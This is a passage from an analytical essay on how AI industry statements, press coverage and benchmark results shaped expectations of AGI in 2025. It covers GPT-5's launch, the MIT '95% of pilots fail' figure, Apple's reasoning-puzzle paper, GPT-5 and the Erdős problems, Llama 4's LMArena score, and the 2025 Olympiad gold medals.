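Weak testimony therefore doesn't leave the belief unsupported, because testimony was never its only support. How much support remains depends on how soon AGI is expected. The typical LEAP expert saw about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. That is respectable support for the view that AGI might come within 15 years, but not for the confident claim that it will come before 2030, which relies much more heavily on the word of insiders. Williams thinks that those who expect superintelligence within a few years are right about the direction of AI but probably wrong about how fast and how far it will go, because extraordinary predictions need extraordinary evidence.

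*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the sceptics' best reply, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It argues that nobody has a precise roadmap to AGI, and that forecasts of its imminent arrival assume AI systems will automate AI research and find the way themselves. But progress has depended on many things, including model design, hardware, data and training environments, and any of them could become a bottleneck. Further progress might also require a breakthrough in cognitive science. The paper concludes that the ability to write and debug programs is hardly enough to show that AI could overcome these obstacles.

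This reply is a valid criticism of the trend data, which come mostly from tasks with checkable answers. Even a steeper line on METR's chart would not show that success on those tasks leads to AI that can do almost any job, which needs a separate argument. But Hattiangadi and colleagues go too far when they call the expectation of AGI soon baseless and conclude that any rational estimate of the risk of catastrophe must be vanishingly small. Not knowing the route to AGI is a reason for a wide range of dates, including early ones. The superforecasters of 2022 had no roadmap to an Olympiad gold medal either, and they were far too confident in putting the chance at 2.3%.

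## How industry statements moved expectations of AGI during 2025

Statements by AI executives in 2025 often influenced people's beliefs indirectly. The press repeated them, usually with fewer qualifications. Investors and governments responded with money or attention, and rival companies with their own plans. Commentators then treated these reactions as a sign that AGI was near. Most of this happened within three weeks in January 2025. Claims that AI was failing spread in much the same way that summer, after GPT-5 disappointed its users.

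### January 2025

Early that month, Altman wrote in *Reflections*, an essay on his blog, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce, and that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. In the essay, Altman gave no date for AGI, did not claim that OpenAI had built it, and did not specify which traditional understanding of it he meant. His prediction of AGI before January 2029 came from a magazine interview published at about the same time.

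Journalists had to supply their own definitions of AGI, and these differed. TIME explained the sentence using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, used a much stricter standard, defining AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Nolan also attributed to the January essay a remark that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which Altman had written in a different essay in September 2024. Readers of the article would therefore have thought that the January essay gave a rough date for superintelligence, when it gave none.

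OpenAI employees posted teasers about the company's new reasoning models, and some fans concluded that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, suggested that these models could produce training data for their successors, and that OpenAI might have reached the point where its AI could improve itself. On 17 January Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, complained about "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved.

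Two days later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that a leading company would announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks, and that Altman would privately brief US officials on 30 January. The article quoted Brown and warned that AI investors have reason to exaggerate small advances. But it also said the expected breakthrough helped explain why Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had just predicted AI that could do a mid-level engineer's job in 2025. Each claim made the other more credible, although both could have come from the same optimism inside the industry. Within about two weeks OpenAI released two useful agents, Operator, which uses a web browser, and deep research, which writes reports with references, but neither could replace an engineer.

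Altman replied to the rumours on 20 January. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and told people to cut their expectations by "100x". But the post did not withdraw anything in the essay, and a reader who accepted it could still reasonably have expected AGI by 2029.

The next day Altman stood beside Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, as President Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House. Son said that AGI was "coming very, very soon" and was not even the goal, because superintelligence would follow it (Gerut, 2025, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*). He gave no definition, date or evidence. He also had a large stake in the outcome as an investor, since SoftBank was responsible for the project's finances and he chaired the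 project.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described the investment more cautiously than many headlines did, saying that the new company "intends" to invest $500 billion, starting with $100 billion immediately. It linked the project to building AI "and in particular AGI". The funding was private, while the government provided the setting for the announcement and the prospect of executive orders to secure electricity for the data centres.

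Oracle's shares closed about 7% higher that day on early reports of the venture, and rose nearly 9% more before the market opened on 22 January, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Nvidia rose 2.7% and the power company Vistra 3.8%. These gains do not show that investors believed Son, because Oracle could expect to profit from building data centres whether or not anyone used them to create AGI.

The first rival to respond was Elon Musk, who wrote on his social network, X, that Stargate's backers did not have the money. Three days after the White House event, Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend $60–65 billion in 2025, up from $38–40 billion in 2024 and at least 19% more than the $50.25 billion analysts had expected. Reuters' *Meta to spend up to $65 billion this year* (2025) quoted an analyst, Gil Luria, who thought Stargate had probably affected the timing of the announcement. That is plausible,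 but Stargate may not have changed the amount. In three days Meta cannot have planned a data centre that would cover a significant part of Manhattan, and Microsoft had announced about $80 billion of spending before Stargate existed.

### From insiders to columnists

By March some prominent journalists were presenting near-term AGI as something that well-informed people knew. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of his New York Times podcast, Ezra Klein introduced the idea that AGI was a couple of years away with the words "That's what people tell me". He meant laboratory staff, researchers who follow their work and former White House officials. His guest was Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's top AI adviser, whom Klein chose partly because he was not connected to an AI laboratory.

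Kevin Roose made a similar case that month in *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.*, published in The New York Times. He noted that the people closest to the technology tended to be the most worried about how fast it was advancing. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, who said that building AGI this decade had become "a near-consensus" expectation. That may have been true in Brundage's circle, but AI researchers in the largest survey expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence only by 2047.

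Klein and Roose were open about whom they had spoken to, but their readers could not easily tell how many of the sources were independent. In the earlier example, a listener starts at a 20% chance of AGI within five years and moves to 27% after one lab leader's prediction. Five independent predictions of the same quality would raise the probability to about 65%. But if four of the five speakers are repeating the first, the listener should stop at 27%. A former official is a more independent source than a fifth employee of the same company, but officials also learn about unreleased models largely from the companies that make them.

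In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter enormously when it came but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. The AI Now Institute argues that AI firms treated the popularity of chatbots as proof that more large, unexpected advances would come soon. ChatGPT did surprise almost everyone, including OpenAI, but one surprise is weak evidence of when the next will come.

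### The launch of GPT-5

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been very large, so the name GPT-5 led many people to expect another jump of that size. Altman encouraged this expectation in July 2025, when he told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he could not answer himself, and that he had briefly felt useless.

TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* reported that Sam Altman had compared the model to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he was talking about AI development in general. If eWeek is right, TechRadar presented a remark about the whole field as one about a product due within weeks. On the evening before GPT-5's launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*.

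On 7 August OpenAI called GPT-5 its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" (*GPT‑5 and the new era of work*, 2025). Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. The company had a reason to impress people, since it was reportedly discussing a share sale that would value it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI did not say GPT-5 was AGI. According to VentureBeat, Altman told reporters on a call before the launch that the model lacked "many things" needed for AGI, above all the ability to keep learning after release. A spokesperson called it a significant step towards AGI and said the term was weakly defined. These caveats were accurate, but they reached far fewer people than Altman's Death Star post.

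The users' first complaints were mostly about the product rather than the model's abilities:

- OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, the previous default. Many people preferred its warmer manner, and some had become emotionally attached to it.
- A new component called a router decided whether a question went to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. Users could no longer easily choose for themselves.
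- The router broke on launch day and was out of action for several hours. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced the next day, Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".
- Paying users ran into limits on how much they could use the reasoning models.

OpenAI reversed many of these decisions within a week. It restored GPT-4o for paying users, raised the limits and promised to show which model was answering. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, thought that routers might still be the future of AI. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) also reports his forecast that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, which raised expectations for its next products.

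Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, but also judged GPT-5 clearly better than the company's earlier models at programming and creative writing. Developers seem to have agreed, as they bought more from OpenAI in the week when ChatGPT users complained most loudly. Altman said that revenue from the API, which programmers use to connect their software to OpenAI's models, had roughly doubled in 48 hours. He was trying to limit the damage when he gave that figure, and some of the increase may have come from developers trying out the new model.

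Many commentators drew conclusions about AI as a whole. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In the *New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this.

### Disappointment and slowdown

Disappointment is the gap between a result and what people expected. A slowdown is a fall in the rate of progress compared with the past. GPT-5 was a clear case of disappointment without a slowdown, and METR's time horizons make it possible to put numbers on both. The best model at the end of 2024, o1, had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, and GPT-5 came out eight months after it:

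| 50% time horizon in August 2025 | Length of task |
|---|---|
| If it had doubled every seven months, the trend since 2019 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| GPT-5, as METR measured it | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| If it had doubled every four months | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| The unusually fast progress that Greenblatt had considered plausible | 8 hours |

GPT-5's horizon was well above the long-run trend but less than a third of what Greenblatt had thought possible if companies succeeded in greatly expanding reinforcement learning. He moved his forecasts later, even though he judged progress in 2025 to be somewhat faster than before, because a sudden jump had been one of the main routes to very early AGI and none had come. He now thought that fully automated AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend.

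METR (2025) also reported that summer that AI's ability to work on its own may recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. In November, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's next major coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and described this as on trend. The horizon was only 18% longer than GPT-5's after more than three months, which is slower than even a doubling every seven months. But the confidence interval, from 75 to 350 minutes, was too wide to show whether progress had slowed, and within days Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon almost twice as long.

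GPT-5's lead over its competitors was small. Wildeford's review of the launch, *GPT-5*, collected independent results. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the model scored about the same as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It did not beat Grok 4 on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and its lead on a test of research skills was smaller than the margin of error. It did improve on the FrontierMath problems, in line with the existing trend. OpenAI had once been far ahead and now had close rivals, which was bad news for its investors but not a sign that the field had slowed.

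Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 gives a different impression. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that GPT-3 scored 0% on HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. The second gain is smaller, but only 33 points were left to gain after GPT-4. On a harder programming test, SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems, while OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5.

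Epoch AI compared the two generations using the most prominent benchmarks of each period, and found dramatic gains in both. This reasonably measures how progress looked to people at the time. It is weaker evidence that the two steps were equally large, because a benchmark usually becomes prominent when models are starting to improve on it.

### The 95% figure

On 18 August, during the argument about GPT-5, Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report published in July by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The following day Nvidia's shares fell about 3.5% and Palantir's more than 9%. Many journalists blamed the report and Altman's remark at the dinner that investors were overexcited about AI. Investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates that week, so it is unclear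 how much either contributed to the fall.

The MIT group interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected survey answers from 153 senior managers at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. It then estimated how many organisations had reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

| Type of tool | Investigated | Ran a pilot | Implemented successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
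| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes every organisation outside the last cell of the second row, even those that never tried such a tool. Among organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20) and 75% failed. For general-purpose models, 80% of pilots succeeded. Some of the confusion comes from a claim in the report's text that only 5% of pilots were producing substantial value, which does not match the report's own table.

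The report also counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might not have counted. The report found that staff at about 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, although only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. Much of the benefit may therefore never have appeared in company accounts.

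The sample was small and not random. If the 5% means about three of the 52 organisations, even a random sample would leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 16%. Critics such as Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School complained that the report lacked the data needed to check its headline finding. Others noticed that Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents and that the report recommended such systems, so Project NANDA could benefit if people believed its pessimistic findings.

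These problems do not show that most pilots worked. Companies plausibly found it hard to make money from AI in early 2025, and other surveys agree. But the finding was about how companies adopt software, and it had almost no bearing on how fast models were improving or when AGI would arrive, although people cited it in arguments about both.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. The best known, the Tower of Hanoi, involves moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on hard ones. As the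 puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, these models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure did not help much.

Many retellings treated this as proof that AI cannot reason. Marcus suggested that the paper might be a knockout blow for language models, and wrote in the *Guardian* about AI breaking down over puzzles a child can do. A child can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs, but the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. A child moving one disc a second would need 17 minutes to finish without a mistake.

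The scoring was equally strict for the models, because one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would solve the ten-disc puzzle only about 36% of the time (0.999^1,023). The score can therefore collapse completely because of a low error rate, without any sudden loss of ability.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. It made three objections. The longest solutions did not fit into the amount of text the models could produce. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution but were still counted as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution, instead of the moves themselves, they succeeded.

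The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the versions it covers. The objection about length does not explain why the models were already failing at ten discs, when a full list of moves would still have fitted. Their success at writing the program is ambiguous, since it is a standard exercise that appears many times in the training data. Lawsen later said that his paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes of its own, but by then many people were sharing it as a refutation of Apple.

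The Apple paper still shows that early-2025 models could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures by writing out every step. This weakness mattered to anyone who wanted to use them without other software, but it is weak evidence against AGI, because agents can run programs for such work, as people do.

### The "Hype Correction" package

On 15 December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published "Hype Correction", a collection of articles on what AI could and could not do. In the lead article, *The great AI hype correction of 2025*, Will Douglas Heaven argued that the heads of AI companies had made promises they could not keep, and that people needed to reset their expectations. His main points were that language models are not the whole of AI, that AI is not a quick fix, that there may be a bubble but it is unclear what kind, and that ChatGPT was neither the beginning nor the end of AI. Other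 articles covered Altman's record of bold statements, the use of AI in programming and in the search for new materials, and the people who still feared catastrophe.

The package was more nuanced than its title suggested. Heaven treated GPT-5's reception as a turning point in the public mood, but he also explained that the MIT group had counted only a narrow kind of success and that employees were using chatbots privately. AI was still improving, though a reader who saw only the words "hype correction" could easily have concluded otherwise. Claude Opus 4.5, released three weeks before the package, had a time horizon more than seven times as long as that of the best model a year earlier, but expectations had been higher still and were being corrected.

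Pessimistic claims lost their qualifications, just as Altman's essay had. "5% of organisations reported a marked effect from task-specific tools" became "95% of pilots fail", and "models make errors in long written procedures" became "AI cannot reason". The main difference was that optimistic claims mostly helped companies raising money, while pessimistic ones helped critics with a reputation for scepticism and newspapers that wanted a new story about AI.

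### Evidence that statements change beliefs

No study has isolated the effect of lab leaders' statements on when people expect AGI. The ideal experiment would show randomly chosen people a prediction such as Altman's, with or without its hedges, ask them how likely AGI is by several dates, and ask again a month later. Two studies come fairly close to this design.

In an experiment with about 2,400 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave each person either no forecast or one saying that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more worried about losing their jobs to automation. Their views on when job losses would come, and on what the government should do about them, hardly changed. This suggests that a single forecast from unnamed experts has little effect on people's own timelines. The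 experiment did not test the effect of hearing the same message from famous executives for a year.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Headlines can therefore change how people feel about AI, at least when they are surveyed within minutes of reading them. The experiments did not measure when participants expected AGI to arrive.

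Public forecasts offer a different kind of evidence because people update them as events happen. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 in December 2024 to about 2033 in early 2026. That question requires the system to have some skill with robots as well as software, so its dates are not directly comparable with Altman's. No single event explains the change, but the date moved later during a year in which several lab leaders predicted AGI before 2030, which suggests that their statements were not the main influence on these forecasters.

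GPT-5's launch gives a cleaner comparison because the reaction came within hours. On Polymarket, a betting site, the probability that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from well over half to about a fifth on launch day. Despite months of confident statements, the forecast fell after a few hours of test results and use. But the bet was about which company led, so traders could have changed their minds about OpenAI without changing their view of AGI.

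So the people who follow AI most closely seem to have responded more to results than to promises. There is less reason to assume this about everyone else, since most people never see a benchmark score and get their idea of what AI can do from the press. During the rumours of January 2025, a few vague posts from insiders persuaded some readers that AGI already existed. Nobody measured how many believed it, or how many stopped believing it after Altman's denial.

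## Announced capability and demonstrated capability

An announced capability is something a developer says a system can do. A demonstrated capability is something someone has shown it doing under stated conditions, in a way outsiders can check or repeat.

A capability can be real before anyone demonstrates it, but how good a reason outsiders have to believe in it depends on the kind of evidence.

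### Kinds of evidence

Evidence for a capability is stronger when it rules out more of the ways the claim could be wrong. The table lists kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion by the developer | Very little | Whether the system can do the task at all |
| A demonstration the developer chose | That the system can never do the task | How often it fails, and on which cases |
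| The developer's own score on a benchmark | A single lucky success | Leaked questions, favourable settings, a favourable choice of test |
| A test by outsiders | Bias in the developer's scoring | Whether the public gets the same system |
| Repetition by ordinary users | A special version or special settings | Whether users judge the results correctly |
| A result anyone can check, such as a computer-verified proof | An error in that result | Number of attempts, cost, human help, novelty |

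A developer's own score is better evidence than a demonstration because it reflects failures as well as successes, but it can still mislead. OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved more than a quarter of the very hard problems in FrontierMath. Science News pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its test data while developing o3. Developers who know what a test contains can unintentionally prepare a model for it. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained that many developers publish a single accuracy figure for each benchmark, so outsiders cannot see which kinds of question a model gets wrong.

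Outside testing removes the developer's influence over the scoring, but testers may get a version that is never released to the public, as happened with Llama 4 and the o3 preview of December 2024. Ordinary users have the released product but can misjudge it badly, as METR's trial with developers showed.

A computer-verified proof is the most certain evidence in the table, but it shows only that a single theorem is true. Measuring how often the system that wrote the proof succeeds requires a test with many tasks.

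### Why a genuine demonstration can mislead

Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly once in ten attempts. A company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). Footage of that success will be genuine, but viewers will probably assume it shows a typical attempt.

Even when a demonstration has not been specially selected, one success is weak evidence of reliability. Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, recalls an example in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcast interview with Patel in which he gave his ten-year estimate for AGI. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought self-driving cars were very close. Eleven years later he considered the problem far from finished, and he noted that Carnegie Mellon University had shown a truck driving itself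 in 1986.

He could learn little about the car's reliability from that ride. Patel says that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. A car that made one every 400 miles would make mistakes a thousand times as often, yet it would still have a 95% chance of completing a 20-mile ride without one. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as good as Patel's human driver, testers would need it to drive about 1.2 million miles without a mistake.

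A demonstration can also hide human help. Karpathy suspected that remote operators were more involved with driverless cars than passengers realised, and that companies had moved drivers out of sight rather than replaced them. He said he did not know how Waymo's system worked. He is generally least impressed by demonstrations prepared for an audience and slightly more impressed by ones he can interact with, but he regards neither as equivalent to a product that has had to work in the real world.

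### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the route from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines". The first nine means a system works 90% of the time, the second 99%, and the third 99.9%. Each nine takes about the same amount of work because it removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. If a product needs five nines, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is a fifth of the work.

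The extra nines matter most for agents, which carry out many steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any failure ruins the task, an agent completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*^*n*.

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time looks excellent in a one-step demonstration but fails almost two-thirds of 20-step tasks. At 99%, it completes about 82% of them, more than twice as many, though the improvement is hard to see in any single step.

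The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, but coding agents often do. If an agent with 95% reliability per step catches and fixes half of its errors, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Agents can therefore improve by getting better at checking their work, even if they make as many mistakes as before.

Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to give cars basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Using a model in a new profession might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because the models still had many gaps, but he agreed that software spreads much faster than anything physical. His claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is an impression from one field,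 and nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

How many nines of reliability a system needs depends on the consequences of failure. Karpathy thinks software that handles people's private data needs as many as a car, while a program written for fun needs few. Research mathematics needs fewer still. A system that solves one open problem in 40 is useful if someone can tell which proof is correct, because the 39 failures waste only computing and checking time. An AI system can therefore make a real discovery while being too unreliable for most jobs.

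### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

A problem labeled "open" here may already have been solved. The problems and their solutions are scattered across decades of publications, and mathematicians have forgotten some of the solutions. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports published by OpenAI, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that the label roughly means at least one professional has searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

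According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to search the literature when it produced a reference that solved a problem marked as open. Sawhney then contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from a university to work for OpenAI, and they asked GPT-5 to look for published solutions to every problem marked as open. It found solutions to ten and partial results on about as many others.

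The claim became stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Sellke's post that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". "Found solutions" could mean either locating existing solutions or working out new ones, but "previously unsolved" was false because the problems had already been solved.

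Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. The Decoder asked why leading researchers would share such a dramatic claim without verifying it. Weil had offered only an assertion, but it concerned ten numbered problems that anyone could look up, so the correction came almost at once. Readers could not check Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI in the same way.

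The literature search itself was impressive. Sawhney and Sellke describe several cases:

- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and any of them might have contained the answer. A version of GPT-5 found the right one on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page.
- The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that proves something more general in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. An ordinary keyword search would probably have missed it.
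- For problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper on a slightly different question and supplied the short argument that turned its result into partial progress on Erdős's.
- The solution to problem 1043 was a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

Sawhney and Sellke did not see GPT-5 invent any references, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Sellke worked for OpenAI, which made the model, but other mathematicians can check the papers themselves. Sawhney and Sellke also solved problem 848 by combining a new idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site. An accurate announcement would have said that GPT-5 had located ten forgotten solutions and helped people find one new one.

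Outside OpenAI, experts made a similar mistake about novelty. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It gave several wrong arguments, including one that cited a nonexistent web-forum answer, and then an elegant, correct proof of half of the result. Guruswami and Gopalan worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. They had confirmed that the proof was correct, but they needed a literature search to find out whether it was new.

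### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta's claim about Llama 4 in April 2025 relied on better evidence, a test with outside judges. On LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own requests, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests.

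Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the performance and cost of the larger one, Maverick, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction because the model with that score was not the one Meta had released. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

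Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation, which helps when people vote on which answer they prefer. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena replied, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the contests and tightened its rules. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes LeCun's admission, when he left Meta at the end of the year, that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

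Meta's sentence was literally true. The score was real, and careful readers could notice the word "experimental." But the sentence misled people because it paired one model's cost with another model's score.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) described a wider problem. LMArena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories.

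Choosing the best score among many versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so luck moves it above or below the version's true strength, and the highest score tends to belong to a lucky version. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies should score about 20 points above its true strength on average.

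Companies usually enter versions that really differ, which increases the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Some of that gain is real, since the chosen version may be better at winning votes, but the company would lose that part too if it released a different version.

Companies can also train models to do well on a particular test. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from LMArena's contests. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks LMArena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

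The team disclosed that several members worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and that they began the study after noticing that LMArena showed their own model to few voters. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the paper does not show how much of the 1,417 score came from selection. The fall to 32nd place is stronger evidence against Meta's claim, because it comes from a direct comparison between the advertised model and the one people could download.

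### Two gold medals in July 2025

At the Mathematical Olympiad that July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, but they offered different evidence for their scores. About 8% of human contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

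| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |
| Graders | Three former medallists, in OpenAI's own evaluation | The Olympiad's coordinators |
| Outside check | Proofs online the same day | Score confirmed by the Olympiad's president |

The choice of graders mattered because the result was right at the 35-point cut-off for gold. If a stricter grader had taken off one point for a gap in an argument, the result would have been silver. Willison reported OpenAI's statement that its three graders had marked each proof independently and then all agreed on the scores. But OpenAI had arranged the grading itself, while Google DeepMind's proofs went to the people who mark the contestants' work. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points in a statement quoted in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini achieves gold medal at Math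 Olympiad* (2025).

OpenAI partly made up for this by publishing its proofs. In *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, someone linked to the proofs within an hour of the first post. Any mathematician could then mark them again, so readers did not have to trust the three medallists.

OpenAI said that its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the contestants, without tools or the internet. A grader who sees only the finished proofs cannot confirm that, or tell how many drafts the model made and discarded. The official grading of Google DeepMind's proofs had the same limitation.

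The timing of the companies' announcements caused more anger than their grading. Harmonic, a start-up that was also taking part, said the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies to hold their results until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company's only contact with the Olympiad had been to tell one organiser in advance, who asked it to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. A user on the forum LessWrong disputed this in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, writing that OpenAI had announced before the ceremony and quoting a coordinator who said that colleagues found its behaviour "rude and inappropriate". A review of both results, *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, puts the announcement just after the ceremony and before the party.

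The dispute about manners does not affect whether the proofs were correct. It does show that companies have an incentive to arrange their own grading, because the one that did so was first in the news by two days. Google DeepMind then published a week before the date Harmonic had given.

### When a sceptic dismisses a real ability

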